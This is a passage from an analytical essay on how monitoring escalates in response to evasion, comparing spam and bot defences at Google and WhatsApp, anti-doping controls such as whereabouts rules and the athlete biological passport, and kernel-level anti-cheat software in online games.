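That is a large increase in breadth and probably in duration, because the system needs some record of where an account's owner normally signs in. It also seems to have worked very well. Bisson (2019), in *Adding a Recovery Phone Number Blocks 100% of Automated Bot Attacks*, summarises a later year-long study by Google and two universities, which found that a recovery phone number stopped every automated attempt to take over an account. But according to Hearn, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence had been tapping the system that the team had built against hijackers.

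### Can a provider fight spam it cannot read?

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. Hearn thought that repeating the fight against spam under such encryption would be like fighting a war "blindfolded and handcuffed". A recipient's device could in principle decrypt each message and report its features to a central service, but that service would then learn who was writing to whom and which links they sent. The service also could not check the reports, so spammers could submit favorable ones about mail that never existed. Spammers could also study the filtering rules once they were on users' devices.

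The last objection seems to conflict with Hardt and colleagues' doubt that secrecy is a robust defence. Hearn says filters rely heavily on secret features and that this works well. The two views are compatible if a feature needs to stay secret only until a mail provider's next update, which may be minutes away.

Levine (2014), in *How can we do spam filtering on mail we can't read?*, was a little more hopeful. Filters can still use IP address reputation, SPF, DKIM and quirks in mail-sending malware when the text is encrypted. But Levine saw no substitute for looking at the body, and expected most people to give their webmail provider their private keys so it could keep filtering.

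Messaging apps offer a better test. Trevor Perrin, the cryptographer who had asked Hearn for the account, pointed out that some encrypted messengers seemed to resist spam without scanning content. In *Spam-resistance of different systems*, Perrin (2014) suggested that they might have fewer targets, make each message more expensive to send, find it easier to penalise abusive users and providers, or benefit from central control. To make email as resistant, he proposed basing reputations on identities that cost more to obtain. This could be done anonymously in theory, but most users would find it easier to register a phone number or credit card.

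WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016, when it had about a billion users, and spam has not made it unusable. To fight spam, it relies on metadata (data about a message or action rather than its content), such as how quickly a new account contacts strangers. It also limits forwarding, bans accounts, and sees recent messages from a chat when a user reports that chat. Hearn had allowed for something like this, writing that central control makes everything "a million times easier" because the operator can terminate accounts and control sign-ups. Hearn's claim therefore holds up best for email, where anyone can run a server, and fails as a general rule about messaging.

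The price of fake accounts roughly indicates how hard it is to evade these apps' checks. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports prices for the year to July 2025. Passing the text-message check cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp, compared with $0.08 for the cheapest platforms. Some of that difference reflects demand, because WhatsApp shows users' numbers and a fraudster often needs a local one. Across platforms, the average was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia. The researchers attribute the higher prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

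So phone checks seem to work best where the state makes an anonymous number hard to get. Hearn had noticed that this was dangerous because a government could trigger an abuse filter, wait for the user to pass the phone check, and then get a warrant for the account's records. He never saw evidence that a government had done this.

An encrypted messenger therefore takes less than Gmail in depth and often more in link to identity and compulsion. For most people, who have a phone number anyway and would rather nobody read their messages, that is probably less intrusion overall. A dissident who needs to stay anonymous may find it worse. (States' own demands for access to encrypted messages are a different pressure from spam.)

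### Proving that a visitor is human

The sign-up checks included CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Early ones showed distorted text. Goodman and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell faster than computers' as one kind of distortion increased, so making the text harder to read was a poor defence. Spammers could also pay people to solve the puzzles, at about $0.70 per thousand by the time of Thomas and colleagues' study. Blind users struggled with CAPTCHAs, and phone checks excluded people without phones, as Hearn acknowledged while still at Google in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor* (2012).

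Websites came to rely more on signals that visitors give off without doing anything, such as their IP addresses and the combination of settings that distinguishes one browser from another. By 2026 both these signals and the puzzles meant to tell people from bots had become less reliable. According to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, AI now often solves the puzzles faster than people do, and privacy tools have weakened the passive signals, the security news site CyberInsider reports. This makes it harder to say who counts as an evader, because people who only want to avoid advertisers' tracking now look much like bots.

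Google went further in April 2026, when it made its CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, part of a platform that follows a visitor from registration and login to payment. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, credits this wider view with an average 51% reduction in account takeovers. Suspicious visitors may have to scan a QR code with a phone. Google accepts iPhones, as well as Android phones that run its Play Services software, which privacy-focused versions of Android such as GrapheneOS leave out.

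The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says the phone check uses attestation, which some games also use. Attestation sends a remote party hardware-backed proof of what software a machine is running, and the machine's owner cannot alter that proof. In 2023, Google proposed building attestation into web browsers, but it dropped the plan after a public outcry. According to an archived support page that PiunikaWeb (2026) found, the phone check was in place by October 2025, about six months before Google announced the new platform. Google describes the check as an experimental fraud-prevention measure, and visitors can still choose a visual or audio puzzle instead.

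Another experiment asks visitors to wave at their camera. Google's software extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand, and Google's *Hand gesture verification* says the company then deletes the video and never links it to an identity. This more intrusive test gained very little, because testers passed it within days by feeding a stock photograph through a virtual camera, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (2026).

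Some companies have also moved in the other direction. In June 2026 Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla proposed Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which would let a browser show that it represents a legitimate visitor without identifying the visitor. Apple has had a similar system since 2022, in which its devices receive a limited batch of single-use tokens, so a website can restrict how often someone visits without linking the visits together. Mozilla (2026) praises Apple's system but objects to its dependence on attestation, which Mozilla wants PACT to avoid. In 2014 Hearn suggested a related idea for email, in which a sender would give up some money to obtain an anonymous credential that could build a reputation.

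### Was it a ratchet?

Spammers' evasion explains much of the increase in monitoring. Providers began checking links, sign-ups and sign-ins in response to particular tricks, which the people who introduced the checks can identify. But filters read the text of messages from the start, before spammers had evaded anything, and phone checks were partly meant to help legitimate users who had been wrongly flagged. Google also had a commercial reason to replace puzzles with silent background checks, since puzzles drive customers away.

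Email providers reversed few of their escalations. Gmail still used the old letter patterns as a last resort in 2014, and the new bot tests supplement the puzzles. The 2023 browser plan was another measure that the public blocked before it was established, but a similar check was then introduced another way. WhatsApp is the strongest counterexample, because it was already an established service when it gave up its access to message content, and spammers were still active. It could do so because it already required a phone number from everyone.

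Email filtering seems to have reached a stable point. Less than 1% of spam reached Gmail inboxes in 2013, and in 2025 Google's *Our latest scams survey sees changing online security habits* reported that Google blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Yet this is weak evidence that escalation stops by itself. By 2007 Google was already testing every message that entered, left or moved within its system, so it had little more of the mail left to examine, and the pressure to monitor more moved to accounts, phones and browsers. Google's checks on sign-ins have worked well, but spammers have found cheap ways past the puzzles and phone checks meant to keep them from opening accounts.

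## How did doping control grow from urine tests to year-round monitoring?

Doping is the use of banned substances or methods to improve performance in sport. In the 1980s, athletes who doped mainly had to pass a test at a competition to avoid being caught. Leading athletes today tell the authorities up to three months ahead where they will be each day, may be tested at home at six in the morning, and have files of blood and urine measurements going back years. Sports bodies have moved from testing athletes at competitions to monitoring them between competitions, much as email providers moved from checking messages to checking account holders.

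The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, sets the rules in its World Anti-Doping Code, which first took effect in 2004. National agencies do most of the enforcement.

### Surprise tests

When athletes were tested only at competitions, they and their teams could plan a course of drugs, stop in time to pass the test and keep much of the benefit. International federations responded from 1990 by testing athletes without warning between competitions (Dragčević, Jakšić and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of doping, anti-doping measures, and sociological factors*).

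Surprise tests require testers to know where athletes are, so from 2004 leading athletes had to file their whereabouts. This requirement came more from the earlier move to surprise testing than from any new doping method. In 2009 WADA made the rules more uniform and had athletes name one hour a day when they would be available for testing. The French version appears in *National Federation of Sportspersons' Associations and Unions (FNASS) and Others v. France* (2018), a case that sports unions and professional athletes brought to the European Court of Human Rights. Athletes in the testing pool filed a daily schedule for the coming quarter, weekends included, and chose a place and an hour between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. when testers could find them there. Three failures to comply within 18 months led to a penalty, even if the athlete had not doped.

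WADA told the court that it needed surprise tests because some athletes took doses of steroids or erythropoietin (EPO, a hormone that boosts red blood cell production) so small that the traces were gone by the time of the competition. It said that others, given a little warning, could drink a lot of water, dilute their blood or hand over someone else's urine. Each of these tricks lowers the detection rate, so testers have to come more often or at times that athletes cannot predict.

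WADA also described the daily hour as a concession, because testers could call at any time before 2009. It said that athletes were now free for the other 23 hours. That is generous, since testers may still come outside the hour, although an athlete who is out then has not missed a test. In the consultation on its 2027 rules, WADA included a requirement that at least one of the three tests planned for each top athlete between competitions fall outside the chosen hour. This makes testing less predictable without adding to athletes' obligations.

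### A separate limit for each athlete

Sports bodies banned EPO in 1990 but had no direct test for it until 2000. The test could miss small doses, and it could not detect when athletes stored their own blood and put it back before a race. Officials therefore looked for the effects of doping in the blood. At first they applied the same limits to everyone of the same sex. For men, these were 175 grams per litre for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and 50% for haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells.

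Uniform limits on blood values failed because dopers adjusted their doses to stay just below them, while some innocent people were naturally above them (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024, *Athlete biological passport*). One study found a haematocrit above 51% in 3.9% of men who were not athletes and in 10.4% of elite male rowers. In 2006 a Spanish police operation, Operación Puerto, uncovered steroids, EPO and bags of stored blood, and showed the public how much the existing tests were missing. In 2009 WADA introduced the athlete biological passport, which records an athlete's blood values over time and compares each new value with the athlete's own history.

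The passport uses a Bayesian model, which starts from what is normal in the population and gives more weight to the athlete's own results as they accumulate. A simplified version shows how this works. Let μ be the average haemoglobin level of similar people, B the variance between one person and another, and W the variance between one person's readings on different days. After n tests with an average of m, the model expects the next reading to be

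(μ/B + n × m/W) ÷ (1/B + n/W),

with a variance of

W + 1 ÷ (1/B + n/W).

Suppose that μ is 150, B is 64 and W is 25. Before the first test, the expected reading is 150, and 99% of clean readings should fall between about 126 and 174. If an athlete's first five tests average 140, the expected reading for the sixth falls to about 141 and the range narrows to 127 to 155. A reading of 165 would therefore be suspicious on the sixth test, although it would have been unremarkable on the first and would have passed every time under the old rule.

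The real model also allows for sex, age, ancestry, type of sport and time spent at altitude, and it tracks several measures, including the OFF-score. This is haemoglobin minus 60 times the square root of the percentage of red cells that are newly formed. An athlete with haemoglobin of 150 and 1% new cells scores 90. If that athlete puts stored blood back, haemoglobin might rise to 160 while the body, which now has more blood than it needs, cuts the share of new cells to 0.36%. Haemoglobin has then risen by only 7% but the score by more than a third, to 124, so a doper now has to keep both figures plausible.

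A range that holds 99% of clean readings still flags one clean reading in a hundred. If readings are independent, a clean athlete has almost a 10% chance of at least one flag on a given measure over ten tests. Three experts therefore review each unusual profile before anyone brings a case. They consider altitude training, illness, blood donation and the menstrual cycle, and they may examine the athlete's medical documents and travel. So the passport needs more data partly to protect innocent athletes. The passport has also given whereabouts records a second use. WADA's *Annex A* (2021), which sets how long agencies may keep data, allowed them to store an athlete's city and country for ten years to support unusual results or refute the athlete's explanation.

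Steroid testing developed in a similar way. Laboratories used to compare testosterone with epitestosterone, a related substance, and treated a ratio above 4 as suspicious. BALCO, a Californian laboratory, supplied athletes with a cream that contained both, so the ratio stayed normal. It also supplied tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid that laboratories did not test for. The fixed threshold also affected athletes unevenly, because some have a gene variant that considerably lowers the ratio. In one study, the variant was present in 80% of Asian athletes and 6.9% of white athletes. The passport's steroid module, added in 2014, sets a personal range for this ratio and for three others that BALCO's cream was not designed to keep normal.

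*Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* (Iljukov, Bermon and Schumacher, 2018) reports that more than 100 athletes had been sanctioned because of their profiles. The profiles also helped testers decide whom to test for EPO and when, which led to more positive results from the ordinary test. But small doses remain difficult to detect, and the more natural variation the model allows for, the more doping a careful athlete can hide. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the passport seems only to keep doping within a certain limit. Even that is useful, because a smaller dose probably brings a smaller advantage.

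Agencies can also use public race results to decide whom to test. Iljukov and colleagues used a runner's recent race times to predict a marathon time of 2 hours 23 minutes 35 seconds. The runner finished about six minutes faster, a difference of 4.2%, when elite endurance runners' times normally vary by 1.0% to 1.4%. Testers took blood 4 and 11 days later and found clear signs of doping, which the runner admitted. Athletes face no extra demands under this method unless their results look odd. But this is a single successful case, so it doesn't show how many clean runners would be tested because they ran unusually well.

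### Night visits, stored samples and investigators

Some substances leave the body so quickly that an evening dose may leave no trace by morning. WADA therefore allowed testing between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., although the Code reserves this for athletes under serious and specific suspicion. Night testing is more intrusive than the whereabouts rules but affects far fewer people.

A new drug may be in use for years before anyone has a test for it, so laboratories can store samples for up to ten years and analyse them again when methods improve. Dopers therefore have to evade future tests as well as current ones. Westmattelmann and colleagues report that retesting about 1,100 samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics had caught about 100 athletes by 2017, who lost at least 75 medals. That is roughly nine athletes for every 100 samples, whereas usually one sample in 100 tests positive. The rate for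 all competitors at those Games may have been lower, since testers had good reason to start with the samples most likely to be positive.

Retesting stored samples was a considerable success, and it required nothing more from athletes than the samples they had already given. It does make oversight last longer, and the stored material can reveal much more than drug use. Retesting may also be better at detecting doping than at deterring it. In earlier research cited by Westmattelmann and colleagues, athletes rated the prospect of a later retest as only half as strong a deterrent as being caught soon after giving the sample.

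Some of the largest cases began outside routine testing. Laboratories could not detect THG until 2003, when the US Anti-Doping Agency received a small amount of it. Police uncovered the doping in Operación Puerto, and whistleblowers exposed the cyclist Lance Armstrong and the systematic doping in Russian athletics. If athletes can beat the tests, it makes sense to look for suppliers, messages and witnesses instead. The 2027 Code, which takes effect on 1 January, comes with a separate standard for intelligence and investigations that WADA lists as new.

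The 2027 rules also let agencies keep whereabouts data for longer. Under the 2021 schedule, agencies deleted most of these data after 12 months. The new rules include WADA's *International Standard for Data Protection*, which raises the limit to ten years for all whereabouts data, including the address where an athlete spent each night. The longer period is meant partly to help agencies refine how they plan tests and investigate "strategies to evade Doping Controls". For the same reason, agencies will keep the log of every change an athlete makes to an entry. WADA says most respondents to the consultation supported the longer period, but athletes were only some of the people consulted.

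### How much doping do the tests miss?

About 1% of samples test positive each year, a percentage that has hardly changed in years despite more tests and more sensitive methods. Laboratories analysed 300,565 samples in 2016. Surveys give much higher figures for doping. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies with 46,052 participants in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*. They estimated that 22.6% of competitive athletes in study samples covering several sports had ever doped, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.3% to 33.1%.

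These studies used methods that hide each person's answer. In one common design, a random device sends two-thirds of participants to the question "Have you doped?" and the rest to a harmless question that half of people would answer yes to, such as whether their mother was born in the first half of the year. Only the participant knows which question they answered. If 30% of all participants say yes, the harmless question accounts for about 17 percentage points. The other 13 points come from the two-thirds who answered the doping question, so about 20% of that group have doped.

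The two figures measure different things. A positive test means that one sample contained a detectable amount of a banned substance on one day, whether or not the athlete took it knowingly. The survey figure is the share of people who admit to ever doping on purpose, including in years when no one tested them and with drugs that had no test. It also covers many people who are rarely tested, because the competitive athletes in these studies ranged from schoolboys to internationals.

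The past-year estimate of 14.1% is a fairer comparison. It could fit a 1% positive rate if testers came on random days and each doper would fail a test on about 26 days of the year. Real testers do not choose days at random, but the calculation shows that a low positive rate is compatible with a good deal of doping.

The survey figures are uncertain too. Fewer than half of the studies estimated how many participants had failed to follow the instructions, and in those that did, the average was 29%. Dopers who lie reduce the estimate, but people who answer at random push it towards 50%. In the design described above, if 15% of athletes had doped and a fifth of participants answered at random, the estimate would be 22%. Most of the studies also came from Europe, especially Germany. It seems safe to say that tests miss most doping, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

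### Did the new measures reduce doping?

Since nobody knows the true amount of doping, Dragčević and colleagues looked for its effects on running times. They took roughly the 250 to 300 fastest performances ever in each of six events, excluding those already linked to doping, and counted how many occurred in each year from 1968 to 2023. They estimated how these counts changed with each anti-doping measure, after allowing for the passage of time, Olympic years, periods when EPO or THG was undetectable, and other factors.

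The table gives their results as rate ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 0.25 means a quarter as many top performances as the model would otherwise predict, and an interval that includes 1 means there may have been no effect.

| Event | Surprise tests, from about 1990 | Blood passport, from 2009 | Steroid passport, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's 100 m | 0.02 (0.00–0.10) | 2.48 (0.83–7.47) | 0.19 (0.05–0.64) |
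| Women's 800 m | 0.02 (0.01–0.09) | 0.12 (0.02–0.61) | 2.97 (0.52–16.87) |
| Women's 5,000 m | 7.68 (0.39–152.13) | 1.05 (0.42–2.62) | 0.44 (0.13–1.46) |
| Men's 100 m | unstable | 2.20 (0.69–6.97) | 0.36 (0.11–1.16) |
| Men's 800 m | 0.12 (0.03–0.55) | 2.53 (0.75–8.51) | 0.25 (0.08–0.75) |
| Men's 5,000 m | unstable | 1.08 (0.32–3.67) | 0.16 (0.04–0.57) |

Surprise tests and the steroid passport were each associated with fewer top performances in three of the six events. The blood passport was associated with fewer only in the women's 800 metres. The paper's abstract reports an effect in both 800-metre events, but the men's result is not significant and is in the opposite direction. The blood passport made no visible difference over 5,000 metres, where extra red blood cells should help most.

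Some of the estimates are too erratic to use. For surprise tests in the men's 100 and 5,000 metres, the model produced ratios in the millions with no upper bound. It also estimated 46 times as many top performances in the women's 100 metres while EPO was undetectable, although sprinters depend far less on oxygen than distance runners do. The researchers suggest that a group of exceptional athletes may have happened to compete in those years.

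Surprise testing began at about the time that East Germany's state doping programme collapsed, and either could explain the sharp fall in women's results. The researchers think the programme's end mattered largely because effective testing arrived with it, but their data cannot separate the two. Changes in running shoes, tracks and pacing could also have affected results. The study is therefore consistent with some of the measures having worked, and the evidence is stronger for surprise tests and the steroid passport than for the blood passport.

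### What athletes think of it

The burden falls on everyone in the testing pool, including the majority who never fail a test. Da Silva, one of the athletes in the French case, had been in the pool for three years without missing a test or receiving a warning when the agency extended his term by 18 months. He complained that his children often saw inspectors on the doorstep at 6 a.m. and that staying on the list made him look like a cheat to his teammates. The agency removed him at his request the following year.

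Surveys suggest that many athletes want the whereabouts system even though they resent it. In research that Westmattelmann and colleagues review, most athletes considered the system important for catching dopers. But in one study, three-quarters said that reporting took too much time, 41% enjoyed being an elite athlete less because of it, and 22% felt under suspicion. In Denmark, two-thirds of 645 elite athletes thought the national testing programme was appropriate.

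Westmattelmann and colleagues asked 146 leading German cyclists and track and field athletes to rate the effectiveness of 14 anti-doping measures. Better laboratory methods, which need not involve any more monitoring, came first, followed by longer bans and a criminal law against doping. Fines and leniency for informers scored much lower. These ratings are opinions, and dopers might rate the measures differently from clean athletes.

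### What the courts and regulators allow

The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the French athletes that the whereabouts rules interfered with their private and family lives, and noted that most working people face nothing similar. It nevertheless upheld the rules in January 2018. The judges gave weight to the dangers of doping, the short time some drugs stay detectable and the international consensus in favour of surprise tests. They also pointed to safeguards, such as the right to appeal and a one-year limit on each term in the testing pool, although agencies can renew the term. They found that the athletes had not shown that testing only at training grounds would be enough.

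The athletes also argued that the tests were ineffective because so few came back positive. The court replied that the low rate was at least partly due to deterrence. That may be true, but the rate would be just as low if dopers had learned to pass, and the survey results suggest that many have. No result could count against a measure if few positives are taken to show that it deters people and many are taken to show that it is needed.

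Data protection law has been more demanding. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of EU privacy regulators, examined a draft of the new rules in *Recommendations 1/2025 on the 2027 WADA World Anti-Doping Code* (2025). It welcomed the idea of a standard for investigations but found the definitions of "raw information" and "anti-doping intelligence" too broad. It also objected to open-ended purposes for analysing samples, including DNA profiling, which can reveal facts about an athlete's relatives. The EDPB considered the rules disproportionate for people who play sport only for recreation, to whom national agencies may choose to extend them.

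The board's most basic objection was that consent is not freely given when an athlete who refuses to let an agency process personal data may have to leave organised sport. Under WADA's final data protection standard, agencies may still rely on consent where the law allows, but they must warn athletes of that consequence. WADA did accept another of the board's points, and now requires agencies to assess the risks before using data in ways the Code does not describe. The draft had made this assessment optional.

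Publicity is part of the punishment for doping, and the EU's highest court has set limits on it. Four Austrian athletes objected to the online publication of their names, sports and bans. On 14 July 2026, the court ruled that a country may in principle publish such information (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The online publication of the names of professional athletes*, 2026). But whoever publishes it must first be able to weigh the interests in the individual case, and keeping a name online for longer than the ban lasts is disproportionate. An athlete who has good reason to expect publication can complain before it happens.

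### What sport has withdrawn or refused

Doping control is better evidence than spam that evasion causes escalation. Surprise tests came after athletes had timed drug courses around competitions, personal blood limits came after they had adjusted doses to the old limits, and the steroid module came after a cream had been designed to beat the old ratio. Each measure was a sensible response to the evasion. The whereabouts rules are a less direct case, since testers needed them to make an earlier measure work. Operación Puerto was a scandal as well as a discovery, but the passport is meant to detect blood transfusions like those the police had uncovered.

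Sports bodies have eased several rules while doping continued. France used to count whereabouts failures over 18 months. The period is now 12 months, so an athlete is less likely to reach the limit of three. France also used to keep athletes in its testing pool indefinitely, and now has to renew their places each year. The 2027 rules end the indefinite storage of names and most disciplinary records, but extend the storage of addresses. While drafting the new testing standard, WADA also removed a requirement for top athletes to file a training location every day, according to its *Summary of major changes IST second draft*. These changes make the system easier to live with, but its main parts all remain: competition tests, surprise tests, whereabouts filing and the passport.

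Monitoring shows little sign of reaching a stable stopping point. The share of positive samples has stayed level while the authorities have learned steadily more about each athlete. The clearest limit so far concerns geolocation. Athletes' phones could report their position, which would save them filing an address and reduce the risk of missing a test by mistake. In 2018 WADA's ethics panel advised against such tracking, even for volunteers, because it judged the benefits small and largely hypothetical and the threats to privacy and data security real. The panel made clear that this was its view for the time being.

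## Why does anti-cheat software now reach into the operating system?

An online game company never meets its players the way a doping tester meets an athlete to collect a sample, and much of the evidence of cheating is on computers that the players control. Companies therefore have players install anti-cheat software along with the game. Over about twenty years this software has gone from checking the game's own files to checking how the whole computer started up.

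The most popular cheats in shooting games are wallhacks, which show where opponents are hiding, and aimbots, which aim the player's weapon. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied 80 websites that sold such programs openly, by subscription, for about $10 to $240 a month. From the sites' traffic and the typical share of online shop visitors who buy something, they estimated that the sites had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and took in $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

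### User mode and kernel mode

Windows runs software in two modes. Ordinary programs such as games and browsers run in user mode, where each program has its own area of memory and needs permission to read another's. The core of the operating system, called the kernel, runs in kernel mode, as do drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as graphics cards. Code in kernel mode can read and change the memory of every program. When a user-mode program crashes, other programs keep running, but a faulty driver can crash the whole computer.

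An anti-cheat program in user mode depends on the kernel for its information. To find out which programs are reading the game's memory, it has to request a list from Windows. A cheat in the kernel can intercept the request and remove itself from the list. Koskinas gives this as the main reason for kernel access in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, an article that Riot Games, the company behind Valorant and League of Legends, published for players.

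### From the game's files to the start of the computer

Early cheats altered the game's own files or the values it kept in memory, which let a player get unlimited ammunition or jump across the map. The server passed these changes on to everyone else. Companies responded by having the server reject impossible moves and by comparing the game's files with known good copies. Neither measure gave a company information or access that it did not already have.

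Other cheats ran as separate programs and read the game's memory, so anti-cheat software began to scan whatever else was running on the computer. BattlEye, which protects Rainbow Six Siege among other games, checks the windows open on the desktop and looks for connections to known cheat sellers. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) reports that BattlEye also looks for ordinary programs such as the file compressor 7-Zip.

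Cheat developers also found ways into the kernel. Windows normally loads only drivers with a recognised digital signature, but hundreds of signed drivers from legitimate hardware makers have security flaws that let other code into the kernel. Microsoft cannot block all these drivers without disabling many people's devices. Game companies began developing kernel-mode anti-cheat in the mid-2000s, and most competitive games now install their own driver.

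An anti-cheat driver that loads with the game may miss a cheat that loaded earlier and then hid its traces. For this reason, when Riot released Valorant in 2020, its anti-cheat software, Vanguard, loaded a driver as soon as the computer started and kept it running even when no one was playing. Riot brought Vanguard to League of Legends on 1 May 2024, according to the fan site NerfPlz (2026).

Some cheats now load before Windows. Secure Boot, a setting in the computer's firmware, counters them by letting the machine start only software with a trusted signature. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can also record what the machine loaded and sign the record for a remote server. This is a form of attestation, which Google uses against bots. Call of Duty and Battlefield 6 began requiring these features on PCs in 2025, and Fortnite began requiring them for tournaments in 2026.

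Riot requires Secure Boot on Windows 11 for Valorant but not for League of Legends, its other main game. Koskinas reports that cheats that load before Windows are more popular in League, as we would expect if the requirement worked. This evidence is only suggestive because the games are very different.

Anti-cheat software gained deeper access to the computer each time it moved to an earlier stage of start-up. Loading at start-up also means it runs for longer, and requiring Secure Boot forces some players to change firmware settings to keep playing a game they already own. Bans have also led to closer identification of players, because a banned player can open a new account in a free game within minutes. Many anti-cheat systems therefore record serial numbers from the computer's parts and ban the machine.

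### Do deeper systems stop cheats?

Collins and colleagues tested the anti-cheat software in 11 popular shooting games. They ran 14 tests, such as altering a game file or loading an unauthorised driver, and ranked the games by what the software blocked or detected and how severely it responded. They also monitored the status pages of nine cheat-selling sites for 37 days to measure how much of the time each cheat worked. The table lists the games from strongest anti-cheat to weakest.

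| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average time cheats were working |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 70% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 88% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 83% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 74% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 86% |
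| Team Fortress 2 (equal with Counter-Strike 2) | User mode | 100% (one cheat) |
| Battlefield 1 | User mode | 98% |

Cheats tended to have a higher average price for games with stronger anti-cheat (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is perfect). They also tended to work less of the time (a correlation of −0.765). The number of people playing a game had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats.

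But cheats were on sale for every game, and in every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked for as long as the researchers followed it. So even in Valorant, a cheater who picked the right seller could have cheated without interruption. Strong anti-cheat software seems to make cheating more expensive and less reliable, but not impossible.

With only eleven games, the correlation with working time is imprecise. The usual formula gives it a 95% confidence interval of −0.31 to −0.94. The correlation with price is firmer, at 0.81 to 0.99. The pattern for working time also depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the table. Among the six in the middle, from Battlefield 2042 to Warzone, the pattern reverses, with cheats working about 85% of the time in the three better-protected games and 75% in the other three.

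The correlation also doesn't show that the software caused the difference. A company that spends heavily on anti-cheat software may also update its game more often, sue more cheat sellers or analyse more data on its servers, and the researchers did not measure the effect of server-side detection. They saw half of the monitored cheats for The Finals stop working within a day of an update, which is more direct evidence that companies' actions make a difference. However, the sellers themselves reported which cheats worked, and they have a reason to exaggerate.

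Anti-cheat software that reaches deeper into the operating system is not always stronger. Overwatch 2's anti-cheat runs only in user mode, yet it ranked above the kernel systems in Apex Legends and Warzone. Warzone's driver detected none of the tests that involved the kernel. Cheats for Overwatch 2 worked 74% of the time, compared with an average of 79% for the six games whose kernel drivers load with the game. Overwatch 2 did well partly because it bans players for lighter offences than other games do and requires a new phone number for each account. The phone requirement ties accounts more closely to players' identities, even though the software has less access to their computers.

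### What players give up

A rootkit is malicious software that hides deep inside a computer and gives an intruder control of it. Dorner and Klausner listed seven properties typical of rootkits and counted any program with at least four as rootkit-like. Two of the four kernel anti-cheat systems they examined met that threshold. FACEIT, used by a platform for competitive Counter-Strike matches, had five of the properties, and Vanguard had four. BattlEye had three, and Easy Anti-Cheat, which protects Fortnite and Apex Legends, had two.

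All four systems disguised their code and sent information about the computer to the company. Unlike the other two, FACEIT and Vanguard loaded at start-up and used evasive methods, such as hiding areas of memory from other programs. The score is a crude measure because being hard to uninstall counts as much as sending data to a server. The companies publish little about how their programs work, so much of the evidence came from security researchers and cheat developers who had reverse-engineered them.

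FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel, so that it could monitor their computers better. Players who did so were less protected against malware, even when they were not playing. Riot could disable or remove Vanguard remotely, and Dorner and Klausner warn that an attacker who hijacked this feature could gain access to the kernel. Easy Anti-Cheat continuously sent all players' hardware identifiers and driver lists to its company, whether or not they were suspected of cheating. Anyone who stole those identifiers could use them to track or impersonate players.

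Anti-cheat software can also make computers less stable. In June 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that could make Windows restart when someone opened a game with Easy Anti-Cheat (*June 11, 2025—KB5063060 (OS Build 26100.4351) Out-of-band*, 2025). Players reported similar problems with another update the next year, according to TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (2026).

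Few players can have known what they were agreeing to. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that EU law generally requires informed consent before a company scans anything beyond the game. Greidanus found that most privacy policies mentioned anti-cheat only vaguely and did not disclose that it ran in the kernel or scanned other programs.

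Game companies nevertheless have a good case for software that reaches into the operating system. One cheater spoils a match for everyone else in it, usually nine people in Valorant. Koskinas reports that cheaters appear in about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across Riot's two games, a figure that may leave out cheaters Riot never caught. At that rate, if cheaters are spread evenly, someone who plays 100 matches has about an even chance of meeting at least one.

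Kernel access also exposes less additional private information than it might seem. An ordinary program can already read most of its user's documents, and one set of ratings in Alangari and Alharbi's review ranks scanning for known cheat programs as more invasive than a kernel driver. The driver mainly increases the damage that a mistake or an intruder can do. Players can also refuse it, and giving up Valorant is a much smaller loss than giving up a career in sport.

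### Catching cheaters without going deeper

A game's server already receives every player's movements and shots, so a company can look for play that no human could manage, using software that runs only on the server, where the cheater cannot tamper with it. In one study that Alangari and Alharbi review, a classifier that analysed mouse and keyboard data from Counter-Strike detected aimbots with 98.9% accuracy. In another, researchers could detect automated players in a Quake-style game more than 95% of the time after watching them move for 200 seconds.

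Such results probably overstate how well the method works. Because cheaters are rare, most of the players it flags may be false positives. Developers have also built aimbots that imitate human jitter and make deliberate mistakes. Many aimbots sold today aim more smoothly than older ones, which snapped straight to a target. Riot uses server-side detection in Valorant mainly against blatant cheaters, whom it bans almost at once. Collecting more detailed records of players' mouse movements would also be an escalation, though a smaller one than a kernel driver.

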